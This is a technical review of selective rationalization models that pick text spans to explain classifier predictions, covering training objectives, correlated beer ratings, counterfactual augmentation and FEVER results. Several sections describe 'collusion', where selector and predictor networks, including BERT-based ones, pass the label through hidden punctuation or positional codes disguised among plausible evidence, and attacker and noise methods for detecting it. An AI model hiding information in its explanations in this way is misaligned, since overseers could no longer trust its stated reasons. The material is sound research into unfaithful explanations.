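On all four datasets, extractors trained only on labels can predict well from text that people left unmarked. The training objective allows this because it rewards any short selection that is as informative about the label as the full text. Many texts contain several such selections, and the loss doesn't favour the one people marked.

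### What the objective rewards

Let X be the full text, Z the selected part and Y the label. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is before the predictor receives any text, and H(Y|Z) measures how uncertain it remains once the predictor has Z. The difference is the mutual information between the selection and the label:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

Plyler, Green and Chi (2022), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, write the training goal as maximising this quantity, with limits on the selection's length and number of breaks. With the usual log loss, the lowest average loss any predictor can reach from Z is H(Y|Z).

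On average, a selection Z from a text X can't leave less uncertainty about the label Y than the whole text does. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) writes this as H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y|Z). *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls a selection sufficient if it leaves no more uncertainty than the whole text, so that H(Y|Z) = H(Y|X). Two sufficient selections with the same length and the same number of breaks have the same loss, even if people marked only one of them.

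*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* gives an example in which "tastes good" and "tastes refreshing" are each sufficient for the same prediction, but neither pair is sufficient if a word is removed. Many explanation methods return only one such set of words. The method in *What made you do this?* (2018) looks for several in each beer review. For a positive palate prediction, a set is sufficient if the model still predicts at least 0.85 when all other words are masked. But the sets can't share words, so the method would find only one of the two pairs above, since both contain "tastes".

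### Three equally telling phrases

Suppose a 40-word film review contains three four-word phrases that indicate its verdict: "a joy to watch", "the cast is superb" and "I loved every minute". Each phrase alone predicts the right label in 90% of similar reviews. The annotator marked the first two and stopped.

| Text kept | Accuracy if the phrases always agree | Accuracy if each errs independently | Token F1 |
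|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| "Joy" or "cast" phrase | 90% | 90% | 0.67 |
| "Loved" phrase | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| "Joy" and "cast" phrases | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| "Loved" phrase and one other | 90% | 90% | 0.50 |
| All three phrases | 90% | 97% | 0.80 |
| Whole review | 90% | 97% | 0.33 |

If the phrases always agree, a second one adds no information, so a length penalty favors selecting only one. Training does not favor any of the three. An extractor that picked each equally often would have the same accuracy as one that matched the annotator exactly, but its average token F1 would be 0.44.

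If each phrase errs independently, two phrases are no more accurate than one, because the predictor has to guess when they disagree. With all three phrases, it can follow the majority. The most accurate short selection then has a token F1 of 0.80, which is lower than the F1 of the pair the annotator marked, even though that pair is less accurate.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a condition that rules out some of these choices. The label must be more uncertain given the dropped text than given the kept text, by at least a fixed amount. When the phrases always agree, a selection must keep all three to meet this condition, because any dropped phrase would predict the label as well as the kept ones. The 3PLAYER model described earlier is trained towards a similar goal. But even a perfect version would score only 0.80 in this example, because the annotator left valid evidence unmarked.

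### When one rating predicts another

All three phrases in that example are good evidence, but in reviews that rate several qualities, text can predict a label without being evidence for it. Plyler and colleagues give the example of "no lacing" (no foam left on the glass) and "light bodied". "No lacing" is a reason for a low look rating, and "light bodied" is a reason for a low palate rating. Because the two ratings tend to be correlated, both phrases predict a low look rating.

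To measure the effect, Plyler and colleagues trained the same extractor on two sets of beer reviews, one that keeps the natural correlations between ratings and Lei and colleagues' filtered set, which weakens them. For each quality, the two training sets are the same size and have equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Plyler and colleagues name RateBeer as the source, but their review counts match those of the BeerAdvocate sets described earlier, so the reviews are probably the same.

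The extractor always keeps 10% of the tokens, which limits token F1 to about 0.70 for look, 0.78 for smell and 0.89 for palate. The table gives averages and standard deviations over six training runs. Accuracy is measured on balanced development reviews, and precision and F1 are measured on the annotated reviews.

| Quality | Training reviews | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
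| Look | Correlated | 76.4 ± 3.1 | 56.3 ± 17.2 | 0.394 |
| Look | Filtered | 81.3 ± 0.9 | 86.9 ± 7.4 | 0.624 |
| Smell | Correlated | 79.5 ± 4.5 | 45.4 ± 16.5 | 0.357 |
| Smell | Filtered | 78.0 ± 5.5 | 79.7 ± 10.6 | 0.638 |
| Palate | Correlated | 82.7 ± 1.0 | 35.0 ± 8.8 | 0.313 |
| Palate | Filtered | 68.6 ± 10.1 | 46.4 ± 29.2 | 0.420 |

For smell, accuracy is about the same on both sets, but the extractor trained on correlated reviews selects much more text about other qualities. For palate, that extractor's accuracy is 14 points higher and its precision is 11 points lower. The accuracies come from different development sets, so they show only that the wrong text was good enough for prediction on reviews with natural correlations.

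Most of the high beer scores reported earlier come from models trained on the filtered reviews. Liu and colleagues chose that version to study false correlations that the extractor creates, separately from those already in the data.

The results also vary widely between runs. Palate precision on the filtered reviews averages 46% with a standard deviation of 29 points, so some runs found mostly the right text and others very little of it. Plyler and colleagues attribute the largest spreads to failed runs, in which the selector had almost no skill, that appeared when they changed the random seed but kept the chosen settings. A ten-point difference in precision between two single runs on these data could easily come from the seed.

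### Adding reviews with flipped labels

Plyler and colleagues try to weaken the correlations by adding artificial reviews to the training data. Suppose a review reads "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific" and has a positive smell label. Its counterfactual reads "This beer smells awful. It tastes terrific" and has a negative one. Across the pair, the words about taste appear once with each label, so only the words about smell help predict it.

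The training data have no highlights showing which words to change, so the method uses the words that a first extractor selects. A language model trained to write text for the opposite label replaces those words, and the rest of the review stays the same. In one beer review, the model changed a smell description from "a bit of grain, fairly mild" to one in which caramel malt and toffee dominate. The researchers then train a new extractor on both the original and artificial reviews.

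If the first extractor picks the wrong text, the method weakens the link between the right text and the label. Suppose smell text and taste text each point to the correct smell label 75% of the time, and the extractor picks taste text in 20% of reviews. In the combined data, smell text points to the correct label 70% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75) and taste text 55% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75). If the extractor picks taste text in 50% of reviews, both fall to 62.5% and the method gives smell text no advantage. At 60%, taste text predicts the smell label better than smell text does.

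The next table shows precision in per cent for the original data and three ways of adding reviews. In "same label", the language model rewrites the selected words without changing the label, which tests whether extra data alone helps. "Antonyms" means swapping selected words for their dictionary opposites.

| Training data | Original | Same label | Antonyms | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
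| Look, correlated | 56.3 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 67.8 |
| Smell, correlated | 45.4 | 41.7 | 11.7 | 61.8 |
| Palate, correlated | 35.0 | 32.4 | 8.6 | 41.2 |
| Look, filtered | 86.9 | 82.0 | 67.7 | 82.8 |
| Smell, filtered | 79.7 | 83.6 | 9.3 | 86.7 |
| Palate, filtered | 46.4 | 66.0 | 10.8 | 67.8 |
| Hotel location | 26.1 | 31.4 | 12.3 | 39.8 |

On the correlated beer reviews, counterfactuals raised precision by 6 to 16 points, while rewriting reviews without changing their labels lowered it, so the gain there seems to come from flipping the labels. This gain closes only 38% to 55% of the gap to the original extractor trained on filtered reviews.

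The 21-point gain for palate on filtered reviews is less convincing. Same-label rewriting achieved almost as much, probably because both methods avoided the failed runs that pulled down the original average. For look on filtered reviews, counterfactuals lowered precision slightly, but the drop is well within the spread between runs. Plyler and colleagues expected little benefit there, since the other qualities barely predict the look rating after filtering.

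Better agreement with the human evidence did not reliably improve predictions. With counterfactuals, accuracy on the correlated reviews fell by 3 points for look and 2 for palate, and rose by 2 for smell. For hotel location, accuracy stayed at about 78%, although rationale precision rose by 14 points.

### Repeating the procedure

If the second extractor makes fewer mistakes than the first, it can produce better counterfactuals for a third. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, repeat the procedure until the extractor stops improving, which took at most five rounds. Their extractor picks one sentence per review. They build a counterfactual by replacing that sentence with one selected from a review with the opposite label, using only sentences from correct and very confident predictions.

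They also revise the earlier theory, which implied that the first extractors in the 2022 experiments made too many errors for the method to help. A mistake does less harm if the replacement text is about the right quality. Suppose the extractor wrongly picks "It tastes fantastic" and the method replaces it with "It smells terrible". The review now contradicts itself, but the new sentence still links words about smell to the smell label. According to their formulas, if two clues are equally informative, the method helps whenever the share of replacements about the right quality exceeds the share of wrong selections.

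The table gives the percentage of chosen sentences that people had marked, averaged over three runs. The beer models learned from the correlated reviews. "Complement penalty" is a version of the method from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which discourages the extractor from leaving label information in the text it drops.

| Quality | Original data | Complement penalty | One round | Repeated rounds |
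|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer look | 47.5 ± 21.3 | 56.4 ± 11.3 | 62.9 ± 23.1 | 66.6 ± 17.5 |
| Beer smell | 56.0 ± 10.8 | 50.8 ± 4.0 | 77.8 ± 11.9 | 93.6 ± 2.8 |
| Beer palate | 23.1 ± 3.9 | 30.9 ± 5.9 | 24.7 ± 5.4 | 37.6 ± 21.0 |
| Hotel location | 71.0 ± 4.1 | 60.3 ± 6.9 | 84.7 ± 2.2 | 88.0 ± 0.8 |
| Hotel service | 66.8 ± 4.3 | 64.7 ± 4.0 | 70.0 ± 5.4 | 74.0 ± 4.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 55.8 ± 2.7 | 50.5 ± 7.2 | 53.9 ± 15.7 | 56.0 ± 17.1 |

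Repetition works very well for smell, where the extractor chooses a sentence about smell in almost 94% of reviews. It makes no difference for cleanliness. For palate, the extractor still chooses the wrong sentence in more than 60% of reviews, and results vary widely between runs. The complement penalty raises precision for look and palate but lowers it for the other four qualities.

A simplified model with two clues explains why results can vary so much. If both clues predict the label equally well, a selector that compares them picks the wrong one half the time. Even if the right clue is correct 90% of the time and the wrong one 85%, a comparison based on 35 examples picks the wrong one about 27% of the time. Further rounds reduce this error if it starts below a certain threshold, but strengthen the wrong clue if it starts above. In an experiment on artificial restaurant reviews, two of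 three runs settled on sentences about food and the third on something else.

Low prediction loss did not identify the runs that agreed with the human highlights. For each run on the original data, Plyler and Chi trained three extractors with different seeds and kept the one with the lowest loss on development reviews. They also discarded versions that showed signs of collusion, where the selector encodes the label in its choice of text. Precision for look still had a standard deviation of 21 points across runs.

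### FEVER: usually one useful sentence

In the fact-checking dataset FEVER, a model has to decide whether a Wikipedia article supports or refutes a claim. Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence extractor nearly matched full-text BERT on this task, with a prediction F1 of 0.901. Although it learned from labels alone, it had a sentence F1 of 0.797 against the human highlights. Its token F1 was 0.737, not far below the 0.871 that DeYoung and colleagues found when members of their team re-annotated 24 FEVER examples.

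When the task is to verify a claim against an article, the extractor has few good alternatives to the sentence people highlighted. For example, one claim is that the actor Joan Crawford had four marriages, and the article's sentences about her withdrawal from public life and her relationships with her children don't help verify it. In 98.7% of the training examples, one sentence is enough, so an extractor that keeps a single sentence can match the highlights. Each article contains evidence for only one label, unlike film reviews that argue both sides. The model also had almost 98,000 training examples, compared with 1,600 for film reviews.

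Scoring can allow for more than one good choice. The Crawford article says that she married four times, and the next sentence explains how each marriage ended. Annotators listed the two sentences as alternatives, and Glockner and colleagues compare a selection with the listed alternative it matches best, so either sentence gets full marks. If the two marked phrases in the film-review example were also treated as alternatives, either would have a token F1 of 1, but the equally telling unmarked phrase would still score 0.

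Other extractors agree much less with people on the same dataset. Paranjape and colleagues' Sparse IB had a token F1 of 0.427, and Chen and colleagues' version had a sentence F1 of 0.369. Chen and colleagues' model keeps 40% of the sentences, which explains part of the difference. In a ten-sentence article with one marked sentence, a model that keeps four can't get a sentence F1 above 0.40.

Even on FEVER, an extractor can choose the human sentence without relying on it for the prediction, because some phrases in the claims are strongly associated with one label. Glockner and colleagues tested their extractor on 717 examples designed so that these phrases no longer predict the label, and its prediction F1 fell to 0.651. Full-text BERT scored 0.645, and training the extractor on highlights raised its score only to 0.678.

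Chen and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on whether their extractor keeps the marked sentence. They changed words in each claim to make a distracting sentence, which they added to the start of the article. For example, they changed "Jennifer Lopez was married" to "Jason Bourne was unmarried".

| Marked sentence kept | Distractor kept | Share of examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 32% | 91.1% |
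| Yes | Yes | 34% | 83.3% |
| No | No | 12% | 77.7% |
| No | Yes | 22% | 73.6% |

Overall, the model was correct about 87% of the time when it kept the marked sentence and 75% when it did not. Part of this difference may be because the examples where it kept the sentence were easier. But 75% is still far above the 50.7% from always choosing the more common label, and almost a third of the model's correct predictions came without the marked sentence.

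Larger language models can also answer correctly but disagree with people about the evidence. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) compared the words these models gave as reasons for their answers with human highlights. In its claim-checking test, which used only evidence the models classified correctly, agreement (κ) was between 0.12 and 0.18 for all but one model, which reached 0.24.

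### Does agreement rise with accuracy?

DeYoung and colleagues concluded that agreement with people does not seem strongly correlated with predictive performance. Paranjape and colleagues reported a positive correlation, but the two groups were comparing different things.

DeYoung's team compared the same extractor trained with and without human highlights. On FEVER, training with highlights raised token F1 from 0.000 to 0.234 but prediction F1 by only 0.001. On the commonsense questions of CoS-E, it raised token F1 from 0.000 to 0.331 and accuracy by 0.001. Prediction gains on MultiRC and e-SNLI were also small. But where token F1 was zero, the selector had failed, so these results don't compare two working extractors. On FEVER, both versions scored about 0.72 in prediction F1, far below the 0.870 of a full-text classifier, so better selections may have made little difference because the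 predictor used them poorly.

Paranjape's team left human highlights out of the training loss and compared four ways of controlling length: no penalty, a penalty on every kept sentence, a penalty only above a target, and Sparse IB. All four kept the same share of the text at test time. Sparse IB had the best predictions and the highest token F1 against the human highlights on all six datasets. The four methods rank in the same order on both measures on FEVER and MultiRC, and also on BoolQ except for a tie in prediction.

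The pattern is weaker on the other three datasets. On film reviews, leaving out Sparse IB, the methods that predicted verdicts more accurately agreed less with the human highlights. On beer reviews, the method that penalizes every kept sentence had the second-best predictions but by far the lowest token F1. The correlation is suggestive at best, because each dataset has only four methods and their settings were chosen by overlap with the highlights.

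The two findings are compatible. A poor training method can produce a selector that misses useful text of every kind, including the text people marked, and fixing the method improves both accuracy and agreement with the human highlights. Once a selector finds enough text to predict from, training it on highlights can change which text it chooses without making that text more informative.

Longer rationales can improve accuracy but reduce agreement with human highlights. When Paranjape and colleagues let their models keep more of each FEVER article, accuracy rose and agreement with the short human highlights fell. A developer who set the length by accuracy alone would therefore choose longer rationales that match the highlights less well.

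## How selector and predictor can come to rely on uninformative text

An extractor can predict accurately even from text that carries no information about the label, such as a single comma. The selector reads the whole text, so it can infer the label and pass it to the predictor through which words or punctuation it selects. Researchers call this *collusion* or *degeneration*.

### A code made of punctuation

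*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives the standard example. The selector keeps a full stop from positive reviews and a comma from negative ones, and the predictor learns which label each mark stands for. The table applies this code to two invented descriptions of a beer's appearance.

| Review | Words a person might mark | Text kept | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear amber, with a thick head. | "clear amber", "thick head" | . | Positive |
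| Murky brown, with no head. | "murky brown", "no head" | , | Negative |

If the selector always judges the review correctly, accuracy is 100% and overlap with the marked words is zero. The real beer annotations cover whole sentences, including punctuation, so a full stop from the right sentence would count as a match. But with about 20 highlighted tokens, the token F1 would still be below 0.10.

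The training loss doesn't distinguish this code from real evidence. The predictor can determine the label from the mark alone, so the selection is as informative about the label as the full text. A single mark also adds a smaller length penalty than a phrase. The selector could instead encode the label by position, keeping the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, whatever those words are.

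A selector can pass the label to the predictor only as well as it can predict the label itself, so collusion should get worse as the selector's predictions improve. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tested this by giving the selector a label predicted by a full-text classifier. The models kept 10% of each beer review and predicted whether the look rating was positive. A full-text model was 87.6% accurate.

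| Model | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Original model with complement penalty | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Selector given the predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Selector given the label, with complement penalty | 86.2% | 85.7% |

With the predicted label, the extractor almost matched the full-text model, but its precision fell by 18 points. The complement penalty, which discourages the selector from leaving label information in the dropped text, restored nearly all the lost precision.

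Another test used only the sentences about a beer's appearance. The researchers trained a separate predictor on the words each extractor had dropped. This predictor was 85.8% accurate when the selector had the predicted label, and 83.1% accurate when the extractor kept random words. The selector had therefore left behind at least as much evidence as a random choice would, yet its own predictor was 87.0% accurate, which is hard to explain unless the two were using some kind of code.

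A rationale can mix evidence with fragments that make little sense alone. One reviewer compares a beer to swamp water and complains of "no head, no lacing". The selector with the predicted label kept ". looks", "no" and "no". The model with the complement penalty kept "pretty gross" and "no lacing", among other words.

The number of labels may matter too. The original model's precision at 10% of the text was 90.1% when the researchers trained it to predict exact ratings, compared with 86.1% when they trained it to predict one of two labels. They suggest that exact ratings give the selector more detailed feedback. A code for exact ratings would also need more than two symbols.

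### A code hidden among sensible words

The complement penalty doesn't stop the selector from adding a code to the evidence it keeps. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show this with a model whose selector is built to pass a classifier's prediction to the predictor. The classifier first reads the full text and predicts whether it is positive or negative. The selector keeps the first word if the prediction is positive and the first two if it is negative. The predictor then learns to recover the classifier's prediction from the number of words kept.

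The selector could satisfy the complement penalty by keeping all the real evidence along with these opening words. The dropped text would then contain little information about the label, and the rationale would look reasonable, but the predictor could still rely only on the opening words. Overlap with human highlights could be high, so a reader could not detect the code from accuracy or overlap.

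A version that selects no odd words would be even harder to notice. A hidden classifier labels the review, and the selector keeps the three most positive words if the label is "positive" and the three most negative otherwise. In a review with both praise and criticism, the rationale would always support the classifier's answer, whatever that answer was based on. A single network could learn to imitate both the classifier and the selection rule, so the hidden classifier would not be apparent from the finished model's design.

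Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale explains a prediction only if people understand how the selector chose it. They tested two extractors on short film-review extracts by replacing single words with words of similar meaning. Among replacements that left the prediction unchanged, the selection changed in 33.5% of cases for HardKuma and 22.6% for the original model. For HardKuma, more than 70% of these changes affected words other than the one replaced.

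In a small user study, graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten examples of a model's selections and then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, which is close to chance. These results suggest that a user would struggle to notice if a model colluded, though they don't show that either model did.

### When each part adapts to the other's mistakes

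A milder problem can arise without any code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls it *interlocking*. Suppose a review has two sentences, and sentence 1 is better evidence for the label. The selector happens to start by choosing sentence 2, so the predictor learns to use only that sentence. The paper illustrates the resulting losses with invented numbers:

| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
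|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The model starts with a loss of 2. If only the selector switches to sentence 1, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor has never learned to use that sentence. If only the predictor switches, the loss rises to 20. The loss falls to 1 only if both switch together.

Gradual change may not help either. If the selector chooses each sentence half the time, a single predictor has to handle both kinds of input. The paper proves that this predictor's loss can't be lower than the average loss of two specialised predictors, which is 1.5 here. The loss can therefore rise above 2 before it falls to 1, and gradient descent may move back towards the original selection.

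A model that weights both sentences by attention trains more smoothly, because its predictor always receives some of each. Under certain assumptions, its loss has no such barrier. But the best weights usually give both sentences some influence, so they don't identify one sentence as the basis for the prediction.

A2R combines the two approaches. Its selector produces weights that an attention-based predictor applies to the whole text. The same weights determine which words or sentences the ordinary predictor receives. Training penalises differences between the two predictors' outputs, and the selector learns only through the attention-based predictor. At test time, A2R uses only the ordinary predictor, so the dropped text can't directly affect the prediction.

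FR addresses the same problem by sharing one recurrent network between the selector and the predictor. In the original model, the predictor tends to learn faster than the selector, so it can adapt to poor selections before the selector improves. Liu and colleagues found that the original model agreed best with human highlights when its predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of its selector's. In FR, the shared network processes the full review to choose the rationale, then processes the rationale alone to predict the label, so it learns from both. Only the final layers differ between the selector and the predictor.

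Sharing the network greatly improved agreement with human highlights on hotel cleanliness, even without any deliberate damage to the model. With three-layer networks, the original model and FR were both 97.0% accurate, but FR had a token F1 of 0.383 and the original model had 0.094. The original model's precision was 9.0%, about what random selection would achieve, since people highlighted 8.9% of the text.

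### Starting from a damaged predictor

The A2R paper tests interlocking by training the predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data, before training it jointly with an untrained selector. Opening sentences are a poor basis for predicting smell or palate ratings because they usually describe the beer's look. They contain the human-marked evidence about smell in only 0.5% of test reviews, and about palate in 0.2%.

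Liu and colleagues later repeated the test with FR. Each cell gives accuracy, then token F1.

| Quality and passes | Original model | A2R | FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell, 10 | 82.6%, 0.615 | 84.5%, 0.692 | 87.1%, 0.728 |
| Smell, 15 | 80.4%, 0.493 | 81.8%, 0.517 | 86.7%, 0.696 |
| Smell, 20 | 76.8%, 0.110 | 80.0%, 0.463 | 85.5%, 0.706 |
| Palate, 10 | 77.3%, 0.055 | 82.8%, 0.455 | 75.8%, 0.577 |
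| Palate, 15 | 77.1%, 0.013 | 80.9%, 0.277 | 81.7%, 0.545 |
| Palate, 20 | 75.6%, 0.006 | 76.7%, 0.006 | 83.1%, 0.529 |

After 20 passes on palate, the original model chose the opening sentence in every test review. Its F1 was almost zero, but its accuracy was still 75.6%. After 10 passes, it was slightly more accurate than FR, although FR's F1 was ten times as high, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have picked the worse selector.

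FR's lead over A2R comes partly from how the models were compared. The F1 scores for the original model and A2R seem to be averages over individual reviews, while FR's matches the harmonic mean of its average precision and recall. If A2R's F1 were calculated the same way as FR's, it would be 0.743 on smell after 10 passes, slightly higher than FR's. Another difference is that the original model and A2R select a whole sentence, while FR selects words and can take them from several places. These differences can't explain the largest gaps, such as 0.529 against 0.006.

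A2R failed after 20 passes on palate, choosing the opening sentence in 97.0% of reviews. To find out why, the researchers removed the penalty that ties its two predictors together, so that only attention guided the selector. The F1 was almost as bad, at 0.022. Since attention should avoid interlocking, they suspect that the damaged predictor's gradients had become too small for it to recover. A2R can therefore help a model move away from a poor selection, but not if the predictor can no longer learn.

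Interlocking can also start from a false clue in the data. In another test, the researchers added a comma or full stop to the start of each training review. The mark matched the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time, making it less accurate than the real evidence. At 80%, the original model chose the opening sentence in 99.9% of reviews when predicting smell, and its F1 was 0.034, compared with 0.532 for A2R.

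In another experiment, where the task was to predict palate, Liu and colleagues damaged the selector instead of the predictor. They trained it to keep a review's first word for one label and drop it for the other, so that the word's presence or absence revealed the label. They stopped once the selector followed this rule in at least 60%, 65%, 70% or 75% of reviews, then trained it together with a new predictor.

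| Target for the code | Original model: accuracy, token F1 | FR: accuracy, token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87.2%, 0.439 | 84.0%, 0.596 |
| 65% | 83.9%, 0.427 | 81.5%, 0.634 |
| 70% | 84.1%, 0.108 | 88.3%, 0.581 |
| 75% | 87.6%, 0.088 | 84.8%, 0.510 |

Without the damage, the original model and FR had similar F1 scores on palate. With the strongest code, the original model was more accurate than FR but rarely chose the right text. FR's F1 also fell, so sharing the network makes a code harder to keep but doesn't fully protect the model.

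Liu and colleagues prove that FR's predictor gives the same output for any two rationales made up entirely of uninformative words, such as a lone comma and a lone full stop. But the proof assumes that the model has fitted the data perfectly. It also doesn't cover rationales that contain informative words, so it doesn't apply to the code in which the selector keeps the three most positive or most negative words.

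### How selection creates a link between text and label

Liu and colleagues (2025) explain how a code can arise when neither the data nor the starting model contains one. Suppose there are 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and every review contains a full stop, so its presence doesn't help predict the label. An untrained selector happens to keep only a full stop from 300 positive reviews and 100 negative ones.

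The predictor receives only the selected text. Of the 400 reviews reduced to a full stop, 75% are positive, so it learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. Keeping the full stop then lowers the loss for positive reviews and raises it for negative ones. Training therefore makes the selector keep it for more positive reviews and fewer negative ones. If the counts become 500 positive and 50 negative, a full stop indicates a positive review 91% of the time because of the selector's choices, even though the full reviews contain no such link.

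To show that a predictor can learn from uninformative text, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep 10% of each review without rewarding it for accurate predictions. A predictor trained on these arbitrary selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews for smell. A predictor trained on full reviews was right only about 58% of the time on the same selections.

The experiment shows that high training accuracy doesn't require good evidence, but it doesn't show that the selector had created a usable code. The predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised the training examples. The full-text predictor may also have done badly partly because it had never seen such fragments.

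### Detecting false links with an attacker

A more direct test adds a third network, the attacker, which also selects part of each review but is trained to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can get a positive prediction for a negative review by selecting a full stop from it. This is harder when the predictor relies on real praise, which negative reviews often lack.

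The attacker changed the original model's predictions very often on all three beer qualities, which suggests that its predictor had learned to use uninformative text. A2I, the training method from the same paper, turns the attack into a correction by repeating two steps:

1. The selector and predictor train as usual, but the predictor must also give each label a probability of 50% when it receives the attacker's text. This extra requirement changes only the predictor.
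2. The attacker trains to mislead the updated predictor, while the other two networks stay fixed.

A review can contain both praise and criticism, so the attacker will sometimes select real evidence. Liu and colleagues calculate how confident the predictor should remain in a phrase that the selector uses as evidence for "positive":

confidence = 1 − b / (2 × (a + b))

Here *a* is the share of positive reviews from which the selector keeps the phrase, and *b* is the share of negative reviews from which the attacker keeps it. Confidence is 0.75 even if the two shares are equal, so real evidence can remain after the correction.

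The same formula suggests why the method discourages codes. Suppose the selector keeps a full stop from every positive review and the attacker keeps one from every negative review. The predictor still gives the right label, but its confidence falls to 0.75, and each positive review has a prediction loss of 0.29. If the selector instead keeps praise that the attacker can find in only 10% of negative reviews, confidence is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05, so real praise now has a lower loss than the code.

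With A2I, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time, the rate random predictions would give. Token F1 against human highlights also rose, by up to 0.090 on beer reviews. The gain was larger on hotel service, where the original model's F1 rose from 0.335 to 0.471 while its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%.

The experiments on two graph datasets used five random seeds each, while those on text used one. The average F1 gains on graphs were 0.014 to 0.036, and most were smaller than the spread between runs. A2I also can't correct a link that the attacker fails to find, and it doesn't target links already in the data, such as the tendency of a beer's ratings to rise and fall together.

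Noise injection, which Storek and colleagues tested on film reviews, disrupts codes without an attacker. During training, it sometimes replaces common words in the rationale with random ones, so a full stop becomes an unreliable signal. The random words are unlikely to be strong clues to a label, so they shouldn't mislead the predictor much. But the method leaves word positions unchanged, so a code based on the positions of the selected words could survive.

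### Why BERT often made rationales worse

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, published in January 2025, reports that a larger pretrained model found worse evidence than a small recurrent network. The table gives token F1 for smell on beer reviews with correlated ratings. G-RAT is an extractor with an extra module that guides the selector.

| Design | One-layer recurrent network | Three-layer recurrent network | BERT |
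|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.418 | 0.449 | 0.320 |
| FR | 0.502 | 0.537 | 0.395 |
| G-RAT | 0.529 | 0.565 | 0.384 |

Adding layers to the recurrent network improved every design, but switching to BERT lowered F1 by 0.098 to 0.145 compared with a one-layer recurrent network, so model size alone does not explain the drop.

The researchers also counted correct predictions based on largely meaningless selections, defined as rationales with little of the human evidence and many punctuation marks, articles, pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions. For the original design with BERT, such cases made up 12% to 70% of test reviews, depending on the cut-offs. The higher figures are weaker evidence, because ordinary sentences also contain many such words. The rate was much lower with a recurrent network.

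The researchers attribute the problem to the way BERT processes text. In each of its 12 layers, every token takes in information from the others. By the last layer, the tokens of a sentence have similar representations, so the selector has trouble separating an informative word like "hoppy" from a nearby comma. The researchers measured this by adding up how much each number in the representations varies across a sentence's tokens. In BERT and two related models, the total was much smaller in the last layer than in the others. The total would also shrink if all the numbers got smaller, so it doesn't measure similarity alone.

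BERT also seems to pick up correlations between ratings more strongly than a recurrent classifier does. The researchers trained one of each to predict the look rating equally well, then tested both on smell and palate. BERT did better on these, which suggests that it had relied more on signs of general approval.

PLMR addresses this by choosing the rationale before the tokens become too similar. The first seven layers of BERT act as the selector, with the sixth and seventh discarding tokens in stages. The remaining five layers act as the predictor. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, and an extra term in the training objective rewards rationales that predict the label better than the full text does.

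With BERT and 10% of the text, PLMR had token F1 scores of 0.568 for look, 0.640 for smell and 0.502 for palate. The best earlier design with BERT scored 0.390, 0.491 and 0.381. Without the full-text training, PLMR still scored 0.550, 0.595 and 0.471, so most of the gain came from the new selector. F1 was highest when the selector used about seven layers and fell when it used many more or many fewer, which fits the explanation. YOFO and MARE also discard tokens partway through a pretrained model.

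PLMR may share a weakness with those two models. In its formulas, the predictor's input is the selected words alone, but BERT's later layers normally receive representations that already contain information from the whole text. If PLMR passes those representations to the predictor, the dropped words can still influence the prediction. Its better agreement with human highlights would then come without the guarantee that makes an extractor's rationale faithful.

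### Disagreement that isn't collusion

An extractor can choose different text from people even without collusion between selector and predictor. One favourable hotel review praises the price, breakfast, staff and location, and says the guests had a comfortable stay. FR correctly predicted a positive cleanliness rating from the words about the breakfast and friendly staff. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because they think a reader should infer cleanliness from "comfortable". But the review never mentions cleanliness, so both passages are indirect evidence. Collusion isn't needed to explain FR's choice, since guests who praise the staff probably tend to rate cleanliness highly too. Preventing collusion would therefore not make training favour "comfortable" over the friendly staff.
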